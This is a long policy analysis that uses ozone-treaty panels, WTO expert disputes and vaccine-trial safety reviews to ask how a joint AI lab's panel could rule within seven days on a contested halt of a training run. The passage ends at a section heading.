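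The technology panel had added up emissions from known industrial sources, while the scientific panel had inferred the total from atmospheric measurements. Both defended their methods and said they needed more information about emissions from particular plants. The gap between their figures would have been much harder to find if one panel had only checked the other's arithmetic. For the same reason, a panel reviewing Member A's dangerous-capability test should check A's scoring and also try to measure the capability in another way.

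Governments also limited what the panels would investigate. One delegation wanted more detail on eastern China, where a discrepancy had begun around 2015. Other delegations objected to naming a region, and the reference to the region was removed from the final decision. Members A and B could easily spend their seven days on an argument like this if they had to agree on the wording of the panel's question.

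### What governments get from a permanent panel

The ozone panels' experience would be hard to reproduce after a dispute had begun. Marta Pizano and Ian Porter, who chaired the methyl bromide committee during Canada's 2024 review, were reappointed in November 2025 for four and two years. The committee has kept tables of the amounts governments requested and received since its reviews began in 2003, so its members can quickly see when a request is out of line with earlier ones. A joint lab's panel could keep similar records of earlier checkpoints' scores on each test and of past scoring errors. Experts who arrived on day 1 would have to reconstruct that history or work without it.

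Trust in the panels is uneven. IISD, the research institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, wrote in 2022 that they "provide the foundation for negotiations". But in November 2025, Kuwait warned against bias and conflicts of interest in the task force on funding. Gareau (2010), a sociologist, argued that industry interests largely dominated civil society's representation in ozone politics, especially when the science was uncertain. Governments also seem to defer more readily to experts when little is at stake. They approved 2.85 tonnes of fumigant in full, but sent back an estimate of more than a billion dollars. A contested halt to a frontier training run would be more like the billion-dollar estimate, so a joint lab should not expect its members to defer to a panel just because it is permanent.

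The panels are permanent, but their experts are not on call. The technology panel told delegates in November 2025 that it met online at least once a month and in person three times a year. Its members are volunteers, and those from developed countries find it especially hard to stay committed for long. The parties postponed a decision on reorganising the panel that month and discussed it again in July 2026, when several delegations described the funding task force as overstretched. To get a ruling by day 7, a joint lab would have to pay a few panelists to be available at any time and let them issue a finding without waiting for the governments to meet.

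## How do WTO disputes use experts chosen for a single case?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers trade agreements among most of the world's governments and rules on complaints that a government has broken them. Some complaints depend on scientific questions, such as whether imported fruit could spread a plant disease. Unlike the ozone treaty, which keeps the same experts for years, the WTO recruits scientists after a dispute has begun, so its record is a useful test of ad hoc panels. Its record on speed is poor. Choosing three experts for a dispute over Mexican avocados took 119 days.

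### Who decides and who advises

At the WTO, "panel" means a tribunal, normally of three people, whom the disputing governments choose for one case. If the governments cannot agree on the members within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. Scientists advise the panel but do not sit on it. *Cracks in the 'Crown Jewel'* (Raghu Ram, 2018), a study of delays in WTO disputes, cites a former WTO appeals judge who says most panelists are government officials or trade diplomats without formal legal training. A permanent tribunal, the Appellate Body, used to hear appeals on points of law, but the Japanese research institute RIETI noted that it was no longer functioning when the avocado dispute ended in 2022.

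Article 13 of the WTO's dispute rules lets a panel seek information and technical advice from anyone it considers appropriate, and governments must answer its requests. The panel may consult experts individually or ask an "expert review group" for a written report on a scientific question. Under Appendix 4, the panel sets the group's task and procedures. Officials of the disputing governments cannot serve, and citizens of those countries can serve only if both sides agree or the panel cannot find the expertise elsewhere. The group shows both sides a draft, and its final report is advisory.

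Disputes about pests, diseases and contaminants come under a separate food-safety agreement, which has a stronger rule on consulting experts. Under Article 11.2, if a case involves scientific or technical issues, the panel "should seek advice from experts", whom it chooses in consultation with the two sides.

WTO panels have put their questions to individual scientists rather than to the expert review groups that these rules allow. No panel had ever set up such a group as of August 2022, according to the WTO's *Analytical Index*, a guide to its case law. The edition current to December 2024 repeats that statement and mentions no later exception.

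*Experts in WTO Dispute Settlement* (Marceau and Hawkins, 2012) suggests that panels choose experts for a single case to hear a range of opinions and to save money and time. It counts at least 13 disputes with scientific experts by May 2012, a small share of the 163 panels assembled by then. But nearly all food-safety disputes used experts, and the paper found only one that did not.

Having experts answer separately would suit a seven-day ruling, because three people can work in parallel without negotiating a common text. At the WTO, the tribunal resolves any disagreement among the experts. A joint lab whose experts were also the judges would need another way to turn three opinions into one finding, such as a majority vote.

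### Seventeen weeks to choose three experts

In May 2015 Costa Rica restricted imports of Mexican avocados to keep out avocado sunblotch viroid, which infects the trees. Mexico asked for talks, the compulsory first stage of a dispute, on 8 March 2017, but waited until 22 November 2018 to request a panel. The WTO's members established one on 18 December, and the two governments then took 149 days, until 16 May 2019, to agree on its three panelists.

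According to the panel's report, in the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2022*, the chair raised the subject of experts at an organisational meeting on 5 July. Mexico thought the dispute was fundamentally scientific and had no objection. Costa Rica replied in October that the case was of a "highly legal nature" and that no issue called for experts. On 18 October the panel decided to consult them anyway, because its own members lacked the necessary knowledge.

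On 22 October the panel asked the secretariat of the International Plant Protection Convention and two regional organisations to suggest experts. One could not suggest anyone, and in late November the panel asked three more organisations. It contacted 19 candidates, of whom 15 were interested and available. It sent both governments the candidates' details on 16 January 2020, received objections on 31 January and replies to them on 7 February, and named three experts on 14 February. The three included an official of Argentina's plant-health agency and a Spanish virologist who had published on this viroid.

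The experts were appointed 119 days after the decision to consult them. The panel spent 86 of those days finding names and checking who was free, and a roster could eliminate much of that work. Objections and the final choice took another 29 days. A roster would save that time only if members had to raise any objections when it was drawn up, before anyone knew which dispute the candidates would judge.

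Costa Rica argued that the case was a legal one, and a state that halts training could argue the same. Member A could say that the real issue was its charter rights and that nobody needed to examine its dangerous-capability test. A joint lab could prevent this by automatically sending every contested halt to experts.

Under the working rules in the WTO's *Costa Rica* (2022), an annex to the report, the panel wrote questions for the experts once they were appointed and invited each government to suggest a few. The experts were to answer in writing, and only on matters they knew enough about. Both governments could comment on the answers, and each expert would receive those comments and the other experts' answers before the hearing. At the hearing, the governments and the panel could question the experts, and the panel could let the experts question one another.

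Much of this would fit into a week if everybody worked full time. The experts could receive written questions on day 2 and answer them on day 4, and the hearing could follow on day 5. The exchange of answers is especially worth keeping, since one reviewer might notice a scoring error in Member A's test that the others missed.

The panel had scheduled the expert hearing and a final meeting with the governments for 2 and 5 June 2020. Because of the pandemic, the experts did not testify until 15 and 18 December, by video. The panel could not find eight consecutive working days when everyone was available for both meetings, so it held the meeting with the governments later, in March 2021. It published its report on 13 April 2022, almost 16 months after hearing the experts and nearly three years after the panelists' appointment.

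The pandemic accounts for a little over six months of that time. The WTO's *Costa Rica* (2019), a notice dated 15 November 2019, shows that the panel invoked the procedure for missing its six-month limit, months before the pandemic and before appointing any experts.

### What the avocado panel found

The panel found that Costa Rica's risk assessment lacked a sufficient scientific basis (Shields 2022, *WTO panel largely backs Mexico in row with Costa Rica over avocados*), but it dismissed some of Mexico's other claims.

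According to Kobayashi's Japanese-language commentary on *Costa Rica — Measures Concerning the Importation of Fresh Avocados from Mexico*, the panel asked whether Costa Rica had relied on legitimate science and reasoned coherently from it. The panel did not carry out its own risk assessment, which would have exceeded its powers. Costa Rica said its territory was free of the viroid at issue, but the panel found flaws in the sampling and laboratory work behind that claim. The panel also rejected Mexico's evidence that the viroid was already present in Costa Rica.

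After more than three years, the panel found that neither government had proved its claim about the viroid's presence. A panel on halts could also find that neither side had proved its claim, and the default rule would then determine what happened to the training run. The avocado panel did, however, keep the facts separate from the choice of acceptable risk. It accepted that Costa Rica could aim for a "maximum" level of protection, but faulted the evidence and reasoning behind its restrictions.

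Costa Rica withdrew the restrictions on 18 May 2022, and the WTO's members adopted the report on 31 May without an appeal. This suggests that Costa Rica found the result acceptable, but it is weak evidence that the experts were right. The restrictions had lasted seven years. Mexico, the complainant, told the panel that Costa Rica's avocado production had grown by 913 percent since they began. Although the figure comes from one side of the dispute, it illustrates why a slow procedure attracts a government that wants to protect its own producers.

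### How late do WTO panels run?

A WTO panel has six months from the appointment of its members to give the disputing governments its final report. In urgent cases, including those about perishable goods, it should aim for three months. All WTO members should receive the report within nine months of the panel's establishment. There is no penalty for missing these deadlines, and even the three-month target is about 13 times as long as Members A and B want to wait.

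Raghu Ram compared 188 disputes with the limits. The averages below include a few very large cases, such as the dispute between the United States and Europe over aircraft subsidies.

| Panel established | Disputes | Average days to appoint members | Average days past the six-month limit | Average days past the nine-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–99 | 48 | 54 | 93 | 87 |
| 2000–04 | 51 | 79 | 128 | 158 |
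| 2005–09 | 27 | 87 | 333 | 379 |
| 2010–14 | 39 | 116 | 244 | 352 |
| 2015–June 2018 | 23 | 99 | 319 | 420 |

At most ten of the 188 disputes met the six-month limit. In every period after 1999, the average panel was at least four months late, not counting the time governments took to appoint its members. The trend is not perfectly steady, and leaving out the largest case reduces the 2005–09 overrun from 333 days to 248. The last row is provisional because seven of its disputes were still pending.

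Consulting experts explains only part of the delay. Panels that miss the limit must give reasons, and Raghu Ram counted them. In 1995–99, panels cited expert consultations in six disputes. They more often cited the complexity of the case (14 disputes), the governments' wish to use all the time available (12) and other requests from the governments (eight). Expert consultations are not among the leading reasons he reports for any later period. In 2010–14 the most common reason was the timetable that the panel had agreed with the two sides (21 disputes), and from 2015 it was a shortage of WTO staff (11).

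Raghu Ram warns readers to take these counts with "a handful of salt" because panels worded their reasons vaguely. "Complexity" can also include difficult science, so the counts probably understate how much time scientific questions take.

Lawyers add to the delay by submitting more material. The average dispute had 94 exhibits in the WTO's first five years and about 300 in 2009–14, excluding the aircraft cases. In EC–Biotech, a dispute over Europe's approval of genetically modified products, the chair estimated that professional staff had spent seven to eight working years on the reports. A joint lab could limit written arguments to a few pages, but it could not limit the model evidence in the same way, because that might leave out a transcript needed to decide the case.

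The WTO must release a report in English, French and Spanish at the same time, so translation delays publication. Panels that missed deadlines in 2015–18 cited translation as a reason in only one or two disputes, while the Appellate Body cited it far more often. A joint lab could avoid this delay by working in one language and translating its finding after the ruling had taken effect.

The staff shortage is a stronger warning. In 2015 South Korea complained about American duties on its steel pipes. The panel's members were in place by 13 July, but the WTO told Korea that proceedings would not start until the end of 2016 because no staff were free to help. Korea later told WTO members that such duties were costing its companies $10 million a month. An ad hoc panel in a joint lab could also lose all seven of its days if nobody had arranged computers, clearances and access to the checkpoint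 beforehand.

### Does it help to bring back the same people?

The WTO sometimes reuses a panel. If the winning side believes the loser has not complied with a ruling, the original panelists hear the new complaint when they are available. The formalities of assembling these compliance panels took about 16 days on average in 1995–99 and about 17 in 2000–04, compared with 54 and 79 days for new panels. The average for compliance panels rose to 81 days in 2015–18, when four of the seven needed new members.

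This is the clearest sign in the WTO's records that keeping people in place saves time. The comparison is imperfect, because compliance disputes are follow-ups to earlier cases and only five of them arose in 1995–99. Even with this saving, compliance panels overran their 90-day deadline by an average of 67 days in 1995–99 and 259 days in 2015–18.

The Appellate Body had permanent members and was much faster at first. It had 60 days to decide an appeal, or 90 at most, and in 1995–99 it took about 83 on average. Its task was easier than an expert panel's, since it reviewed points of law and did not have to gather facts. By 2015–18 its average had passed 200 days, as its members dealt with overlapping appeals, empty seats and too few staff. A standing panel on halts could slow down in the same way if governments left its seats empty, which a government that expected to order halts might be happy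 to do.

### What may experts not do?

The Appellate Body set two limits on the use of experts, the first in Japan–Agricultural Products II (1999). Japan required exporters to test a pest treatment separately on each variety of fruit, and the United States argued that a less restrictive method would protect Japan equally well. The panel concluded from its experts' evidence that measuring how much fumigant each variety absorbed would be such a method. It ruled against Japan on that basis, although the United States had never proposed this method.

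The Appellate Body held that this was an error. A panel may use experts to understand and evaluate what the two sides have submitted, "but not to make the case for a complaining party". The rule keeps the burden of proof where the treaty puts it and protects a government from losing to an argument its opponent never made.

The WTO's rule would be a bad one for a joint lab. Suppose Member B complains only that Member A's test counted failed attacks as successes. The experts find that the scoring was correct but that the answers had leaked into the training data. Under the WTO's rule, the panel could not use the leak to rule for B, so the members would be relying on a worthless test because B had misidentified its flaw. It would be better to let the experts raise any flaw they found and give A a day to respond. The experts should also be free to raise evidence of danger that A had overlooked.

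The Appellate Body set its other limit in Australia–Apples in 2010. The panel had asked its experts whether Australia could achieve its chosen level of protection by admitting only mature apples without symptoms of disease. The Appellate Body had reservations about the question. Experts could help estimate the risk from such apples, but the panel itself had to decide the legal question of whether that risk met Australia's standard.

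Panels may still ask experts about more than science, as long as the panel makes the legal decision. In a later dispute over India's agricultural imports, the Appellate Body allowed a panel to ask the world animal-health organisation what the organisation's own code meant.

This division of labour would be worth copying. Experts could report how much a model helped novices with a dangerous task, and lawyers could decide whether that met the charter's conditions for a halt. If the charter used a vague phrase such as "unacceptable danger", the lawyers might need more than seven days to decide what it meant.

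A WTO panel may reject the advice of the experts it appoints, but Marceau and Hawkins cite research by the legal scholar Michelle Grando which found that panels usually give that advice great weight. This is one reason governments fight over appointments. In the second dispute over hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body faulted the panel for consulting experts whose independence was in doubt.

### The standing experts whom no panel consulted

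The WTO's agreement on subsidies also provides for a standing expert body, the Permanent Group of Experts, made up of five independent specialists in subsidies and trade. A panel may ask the group whether a government's measure is a prohibited subsidy. The group must then review the evidence, hear from the accused government and report its conclusions, which the panel must accept "without modification".

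No panel had consulted the group by 2012, according to Marceau and Hawkins. They presume that panels were reluctant because they would have to accept its conclusions. The central legal question in such a case is whether a subsidy is prohibited, so a panel that referred that question to the group would give away much of its own job.

That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because panels had also not used expert bodies whose advice did not bind them. The customs valuation agreement lets a panel refer technical questions to a standing committee on which every WTO member may have a seat. The panel must consider the committee's report but need not accept it, yet no panel had used the committee in a dispute by 2012. Panels have also not used expert review groups, which are purely advisory. They may prefer to choose their own experts and hear them separately.

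Panels have been more willing to consult the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a permanent organisation with its own economists. They did so in disputes over India's import restrictions and the Dominican Republic's rules on cigarettes. Under the main trade treaty, the WTO must consult the IMF on problems with currency reserves, the balance of payments or exchange arrangements, and is expected to accept the IMF's factual findings. The IMF can settle an economic fact, such as the state of a country's reserves, while the panel still decides whether the country broke the rules.

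A joint lab would do better to follow the IMF arrangement than the one for subsidies. If a council or tribunal could choose whether to consult the standing panel, it might avoid doing so for years, and the experts would have no experience when a serious halt came.

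## How have medicine regulators reviewed safety halts within days?

Medicine regulators have reviewed safety halts in about a week, while WTO panels take years. In September 2020 Britain's regulator let a vaccine trial restart six days after it was paused over a volunteer's illness. In March 2021 a European committee gave its first view on fatal blood clots in people who had received the same vaccine, about a week after several governments had suspended its use. The experts found it harder to determine what had caused the illnesses. The European committee revised its view of the clots three weeks later, and the trial's published results still listed the volunteer's illness as possibly related to the vaccine.

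### One illness and two regulators

The University of Oxford and the drug company AstraZeneca were testing their COVID-19 vaccine in several countries when a British volunteer fell ill. She had symptoms consistent with transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord that can cause weakness and paralysis. The developers voluntarily paused vaccination in all their trials on 6 September 2020 so that an independent committee could review the safety data, according to the university's *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume*.

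Oxford announced the British restart on 12 September. *Oxford and AstraZeneca resume coronavirus vaccine trial* (Pylas, 2020) reported that the independent committee and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, supported it. Brazil cleared its trial at about the same time, and South Africa, India and Japan had followed by 2 October. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not clear the American trial until 23 October, 47 days after the pause began.

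The MHRA reviewed the volunteer's case, but according to Bloomberg Businessweek, American officials wanted details of every neurological event in anyone who had ever received the vaccine. They also asked for data from trials of Oxford's earlier vaccines against other diseases, which used the same modified chimpanzee virus. Some of these data were not in the format the FDA required, according to *FDA widens U.S. safety inquiry into AstraZeneca coronavirus vaccine* (Taylor and Levine, 2020).

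The Americans also had less access to the evidence. Scientific American's *NIH ‘Very Concerned’ about Serious Side Effect in Coronavirus Vaccine Trial* reported that more than a week after the pause, the US National Institutes of Health had no blood or tissue samples from the volunteer. The American trial had its own safety board. Jesse Goodman, a former chief scientist of the FDA, expected the agency to ask why the British committee had felt reassured, and complained that outsiders had too little information to tell.

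Mistrust probably prolonged the FDA's review. Some American officials had already lost confidence in the developers because of a dosing error in the British trial. AstraZeneca did not mention the error on a call with the FDA two days after the pause began, according to a New York Times story quoted in KFF Health News' *New Results Confirm AstraZeneca’s Half-Dose ‘Mistake’ Is 90% Effective*. Three former officials told Bloomberg Businessweek that the company was slow to send the data they wanted. AstraZeneca said at the time that it was working with the FDA to help the review along. It is unclear how much of the 47 days the FDA spent waiting for data rather than analysing them.

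The FDA reached the same conclusion as the other regulators. Its wider search may have justified more confidence in that conclusion, but it gave AstraZeneca's rivals Pfizer and Moderna almost seven weeks to move ahead with their American trials. Hildegund Ertl, a vaccine researcher interviewed in *With AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine trials on hold in the U.S* (Kahn, 2020), thought the FDA was too cautious, but she also said that public distrust of vaccines and the risk of lawsuits gave it reason to be more careful than European regulators.

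In a joint lab, Member A could prolong a halt in the same way by asking for one more set of data, even if it expected to learn nothing from it. The charter should therefore specify which model evidence the lab must hand over, and in what format. It should also let the panel refuse to wait for material that has little bearing on the disputed test.

The two regulators had to decide only whether more volunteers could safely receive the vaccine while doctors watched for a second case. They did not have to establish what had made the volunteer ill. *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2* (Voysey, Clemens and colleagues, 2021) classed her illness as possibly related to vaccination. An independent committee of neurologists thought the most likely diagnosis was a form of spinal cord damage with no known cause.

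That is easier than finding a cause, but it involves judging how much risk is acceptable. If a joint lab's panel could not tell whether Member A's test was sound, the governments would have to decide whether to continue the run under closer monitoring.

### What can a data monitoring committee see?

A data monitoring committee is a group of experts, independent of the company or institution sponsoring a trial, who review the results as they come in. Most large vaccine trials are blinded, meaning that volunteers, their doctors and the sponsor's staff do not know who received the vaccine and who received a placebo. Blinding keeps people's hopes for the vaccine from influencing how they report or assess an illness. It also prevents the sponsor from comparing the two groups during the trial.

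The committee can make that comparison because it is generally the only group that sees both safety and effectiveness results, split by treatment, during a trial, according to the law firm King & Spalding's (2024) summary of FDA draft guidance. If a volunteer falls seriously ill, the committee can find out whether that person received the vaccine.

*Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*, by Joffe, Babiker and colleagues, describes the board they served on. The US government created it in June 2020 to monitor all the COVID-19 vaccine trials it was funding. The board had 11 members, from the United States, Brazil, South Africa and Britain, and a quorum of seven. They met by video, usually for two or three hours, and could meet at short notice or on a weekend. Between meetings they discussed serious illnesses by email, and they received at least several new reports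 each week.

Before each meeting, the members received a report through a secure website, and one clinician and one statistician led the review. The members first talked privately, then company representatives joined them and presented figures for all volunteers combined. After the representatives left, separate statisticians, who were paid by the company but otherwise independent of it, showed the members the results for each group. The members agreed on their advice in private and gave it to an oversight group of three, one of whom represented the company.

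A joint lab could copy much of this. Its panel could receive test results from every checkpoint as the run went on. Lab engineers could answer questions and then leave before the panel discussed the evidence. The panel could also score transcripts blind, with those from the halted model mixed with those from an earlier checkpoint. Blinding would make it harder for a panelist from Member B's country to favour B, even unconsciously.

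The American board's advice was not binding, but it could embarrass a company. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79 percent effective in the American trial. The board objected that the company had chosen the most favourable data over the most recent, and a government institute publicised the concern within hours. AstraZeneca then reviewed 49 more infections in two days and lowered the figure to 76 percent. Bloomberg Businessweek says such a review normally takes weeks. The new figure was still provisional because the company had 14 possible or probable cases left to assess.

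The board was right that newer data existed, but those data barely changed the result. Anthony Fauci, who headed the institute, said the following week that he had not questioned the company's data. AstraZeneca's executives complained that nobody had contacted them before the criticism became public. A joint lab's panel should be free to publish a disagreement like this, but it would be better to call the lab first.

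Members of the board could not have financial ties to companies developing COVID-19 vaccines. KFF Health News reported that one member had received about $430,000 in 2019 as a director of Gilead, which makes the antiviral drug remdesivir. Joffe and colleagues disclose his position on Gilead's board. The rule was fairly narrow and allowed the position because Gilead's product was a treatment, not a vaccine.

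### A restart that looked safer than it was

Another American trial is a better test of whether quick reviews are accurate. In October 2020 Johnson & Johnson paused its vaccine trial after a 25-year-old volunteer had a blood clot and bleeding in his brain. The company concluded that the vaccine had not caused the clot and announced a restart less than two weeks after the pause. The monitoring board endorsed the restart, and no further cases appeared in the trial.

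The volunteer had an unusual combination of a blood clot and a low count of platelets, the cells that help clots form. After the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use, doctors reported similar cases in people outside the trial. US health authorities recommended a pause in vaccination and lifted it ten days later, after further review.

In hindsight, the company was probably wrong to call the first case unrelated. The restart is easier to defend, because the authorities later decided that people should keep receiving the vaccine even when there were more cases to consider. But a single case was too little evidence to show how the vaccine would affect millions of people. If Member A halted a training run because of one alarming transcript, a panel could likewise check all the available evidence, find no pattern and still be wrong about the danger.

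### Twenty-five cases among twenty million people

In mid-March 2021 Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine after several recipients developed rare blood clots. Germany and others followed within days, although the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, recommended continuing to use it. Mahase reports in *AstraZeneca vaccine is not linked to increased risk of blood clots* that sixteen EU countries had stopped using the vaccine.

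EMA's standing committee on medicine safety, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, held an extraordinary meeting on 18 March and issued a preliminary finding the same day. About 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. The committee examined 25 reports in detail, according to EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). Eighteen were of clots in the veins that drain the brain, and seven were of clots forming in many blood vessels at once. Nine of the patients had died.

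The committee estimated how many cases would have occurred without the vaccine by applying the normal rate of each illness, called the background rate, to the number of people vaccinated and the time since their injections. For people under 50, it expected 1.35 cases of the brain clots within 14 days of vaccination, but doctors had reported 12. It expected fewer than one case of the other condition, and there had been five. It found no similar excess among older people.

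The committee had also received 469 reports of blood clots of all kinds, fewer than it would have expected without the vaccine. It therefore concluded that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clots. It said a link with the rare clots was "not proven, but is possible". It judged that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks and recommended warning patients and doctors.

These conclusions were compatible but easy to confuse. The title of Mahase's news report in the BMJ, a medical journal, was accurate about clots in general, but a reader could miss that one rare kind was almost nine times as common as expected in younger people. A panel on AI halts should state separately whether the test was sound and whether the model has the dangerous ability. Otherwise, Members A and B will each quote only the finding that supports their side.

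EMA later brought in more specialists, convening an ad hoc group on 29 March that included haematologists, neurologists and epidemiologists, according to EMA's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine*. The group discussed how the vaccine might cause the clots, who might be most at risk and what further data the agency needed. It made no ruling, and its discussion went to the standing committee, which was due to meet the following week.

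On 7 April, twenty days after the preliminary finding, EMA said there was a possible link to the clots and recommended listing them as a rare side effect. By then it had received 222 reports of clots in the brain and abdomen. That total can't be compared directly with the 25 cases in March because it covered different kinds of clot. The agency still thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

British estimates rose too. On 18 March, the MHRA was investigating five reports of brain clots with low platelets, or fewer than one per million people vaccinated, according to CIDRAP's *European regulators say AstraZeneca vaccine safe, but can't rule out rare events*. By early April, it estimated the incidence of brain clots at about four per million. Some of the increase may have come from doctors looking harder once they knew what to look for.

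EMA's sequence would suit a joint lab. The standing committee consulted experts in blood disorders before issuing its first finding, but it did not wait for the larger group to meet. Waiting would have left governments without a finding for another eleven days. A joint lab's panel could similarly rule by day 7 and then ask specialists, such as experts in biological weapons, to check the ruling for mistakes.

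### Which governments followed the advice?

EMA could recommend that countries continue using the vaccine, but each government ran its own vaccination campaign. Within a day of the March finding, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain were preparing to resume vaccinations with it. Most of the countries that had suspended the vaccine resumed using it, but Denmark and Norway never returned it to their national programmes.

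Germany resumed using the vaccine, then suspended it for people under 60 at the end of March, a week before EMA revised its finding. German doctors had reported 31 cases of the brain clots after about 2.7 million doses, and nine of the patients had died. Canada, where EMA has no authority, stopped giving the vaccine to people aged 55 and under. In April, Britain advised against it for people under 30.

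The countries that resumed had reasons beyond deference to EMA. According to CIDRAP, governments had mostly stopped as a precaution while the agency investigated, so they had a reason to restart once it reported. Many were also short of vaccine.

Denmark and Norway may have accepted the science in EMA's March finding even though they declined to resume using the vaccine. EMA says that national campaigns may differ according to infection rates, vaccine supply and which groups have priority. A country with few infections and plenty of another vaccine had less to gain from accepting a small risk of fatal clots.

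Germany could vaccinate its pensioners while Denmark gave the same product to nobody, but members of a joint lab could not act separately in this way, because a shared training run is either running or stopped for all of them. If Member A ignored an advisory finding and kept the halt in place, the run would stay stopped for Member B too. The case for making findings of fact binding is therefore stronger in a joint lab than it was for EMA.

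### Why were some reviews faster than others?

The quickest reviewers, EMA's committee and the trial's independent safety committee, already existed, whereas the WTO's avocado panel needed 119 days to recruit three scientists. But permanence alone does not explain the difference, because the FDA is also permanent and took nearly eight times as long as the MHRA to review the same illness, despite having far more staff than any panel on AI halts would have.

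Access to data probably mattered more. National authorities were already reporting suspected side effects to the EMA, and the MHRA could share what it had learned from about 11 million vaccinations. The FDA had to request records from a company that former US officials said was slow to supply them. A standing panel in a joint lab would lose much of its advantage if it could read the training logs only after a dispute began.

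It also mattered that EMA only had to decide whether the reports so far were a reason to stop using the vaccine. It could wait to work out how the vaccine might have caused the reported problems because it was investigating a "safety signal", which is information about a possible side effect that merits further study. That procedure let the committee publish a preliminary view and change it without admitting that the first one had been careless. The members of a joint lab would have to give their panel the same freedom by letting it issue provisional rulings.

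### Counting cases when nobody knows the normal rate

EMA's method depended on knowing roughly how often clots occur in people who have not had the vaccine. Even then, the committee had to use figures from before the pandemic, because COVID-19 itself can cause clotting. There may be no such figure for a new danger in an AI model. For example, nobody can look up how often a model of a given size would normally help a novice make a weapon.

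In 1976 the United States stopped a mass vaccination programme against swine flu after doctors began diagnosing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, in people who had received the vaccine. According to Scientific American, nobody knew at the time how common the disorder was, so doctors could not easily tell whether the vaccine was responsible. Scientists eventually found that it had caused about one extra case per 100,000 people. They could diagnose the disorder and study a large vaccinated population, whereas a panel reviewing a half-trained model might have no clearly identifiable harm and no comparable population to study.

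The panel could make its own comparisons by having engineers run Member A's test on earlier checkpoints and publicly available models. If those models did equally well, the halted run would look less exceptional, though the older models might be dangerous too. Engineers could also repeat the test hundreds of times on the same checkpoint, starting afresh each time, which doctors cannot do when giving a patient an injection. This would show how often the model completed the task under test conditions, but not how often somebody would use it to cause harm.

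The missing background rate would matter less if Members A and B disagreed only about the scoring. To check whether A had counted failed attacks as successes, reviewers would need the transcripts and a definition of success, but not an estimate of how common successful attacks are in the outside world. A seven-day review could work better for that sort of dispute than it did for the vaccine cases. It would be much less suitable for a claim that a model had developed some unfamiliar form of deception.

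Vaccine regulators could also expect to learn of their mistakes when doctors reported more sick people. EMA revised its finding because such reports kept arriving. Restarting a training run might produce no comparable warning, since a model can gain a dangerous ability without using it. The panel would have to schedule new tests at later checkpoints, or it might never learn it was wrong.

Nobody in the 2020 trial had much reason to defend the pause. Oxford and AstraZeneca had stopped voluntarily and wanted to restart, and pauses are common enough in drug trials that lifting one embarrasses nobody. Member A, by contrast, might have accused the lab, in front of the other governments, of creating a dangerous model, so a panel ruling against it could hurt its reputation. Short safety pauses would need to become routine in a joint lab before its members could treat them as calmly as doctors do.

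## How fast can a panel be appointed after a dispute begins?

An outside institution can name a judge within hours if it does not have to wait for the two sides to agree. In 2025, the SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm received three requests for emergency arbitrators and appointed each arbitrator within 12 hours, according to its *Statistics 2025*. Governments that choose a panel together often take months, as they did at the WTO, and some have kept a panel from forming at all. Ad hoc panels are therefore slow to appoint mainly when the disputing sides control the appointments. It is much harder to shorten the time new panelists then need to learn how the system in dispute works.

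### How governments stop a panel from forming

Much of the evidence on blocked panels comes from regional trade agreements, in which a few countries open their markets to one another. Falls (2022) reports in *Barriers to Panel Composition in RTA Dispute Settlement* that more than 250 of the nearly 400 agreements in force provide for ad hoc panels. Most of these provisions have never been used, and many contain flaws that would let one government delay or prevent a panel.

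The simplest way for a party to block a panel is to not name its panelist. In March 2021 the EU began a case over Algeria's trade restrictions and named its panelist. Algeria had two months to name a second, but their agreement had no procedure for filling the seat if it didn't. By October 2022 Algeria still had not named anyone.

A government can also reject every candidate. In 2000 Mexico wanted a panel under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) to rule on American limits on its sugar exports. The agreement called for a roster of up to 30 experts, and either side could veto a candidate from outside it without giving a reason. No roster existed at the time, so the United States could veto everyone, and it held up the panel for 16 months. Mexico eventually gave up on the panel and retaliated.

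NAFTA's roster repeatedly lapsed because its members' terms ended after three years and all three governments had to approve replacements. The governments held at least six rounds of talks between 1997 and 2004 and filled all 30 places in 2006, but had let the roster lapse again by 2009. Experts on a joint lab's roster should keep their places until someone replaces them.

Governments have also fought over what kind of experts to appoint. In the late 1980s, under the trade system that preceded the WTO, the United States wanted a technical panel to consider a European ban on hormone-treated beef, while the Europeans wanted the panel to include lawyers too. The United States rejected this, put a 100 percent tariff on European food products, and then would not allow a panel on the tariff unless the Europeans accepted a technical panel on the beef, which they never did. Members A and B could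 easily have the same quarrel about a halt, so the charter should specify the mix of expertise in advance.

Falls gives the time that governments took to form several panels:

| Dispute | Complete roster in place? | Time the agreement allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border trucking, NAFTA | No | 30 days | Almost 17 months |
| Medicines, El Salvador and Mexico | No | 20 days | Almost 15 months |
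| Poultry, EU and Southern African Customs Union | Yes | 25 days | Nearly 20 months |
| Labour rights, EU and South Korea; wood exports, EU and Ukraine | Yes | 10–15 days | About 6–7 months each |
| Solar panels, Canada and United States | Yes | 35 days | 46 days |
| Car parts, Mexico and United States | Yes | 40 days | 75 days |
| Dairy, United States and Canada | Yes | 35 days | 41 days |

A roster alone isn't enough, since the three EU disputes had one and still took at least six months. The last three cases, which arose under NAFTA's successor, the USMCA, went faster. The USMCA lets each country nominate up to ten people and puts all the nominees on the roster if the governments cannot agree within 30 days. If the accused government refuses to take part in forming a panel, the complaining government can appoint the panelists itself.

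All three USMCA panels were still late. In the two slowest cases, the United States, as the accused party, chose panelists from outside the roster. The other side could veto such a choice, but a veto would have delayed the panel further. Falls recommends requiring governments to choose from the roster. A joint lab should require the same of its members, because Member A loses nothing from another week of argument over panelists while its halt remains in force.

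### Letting an outsider choose

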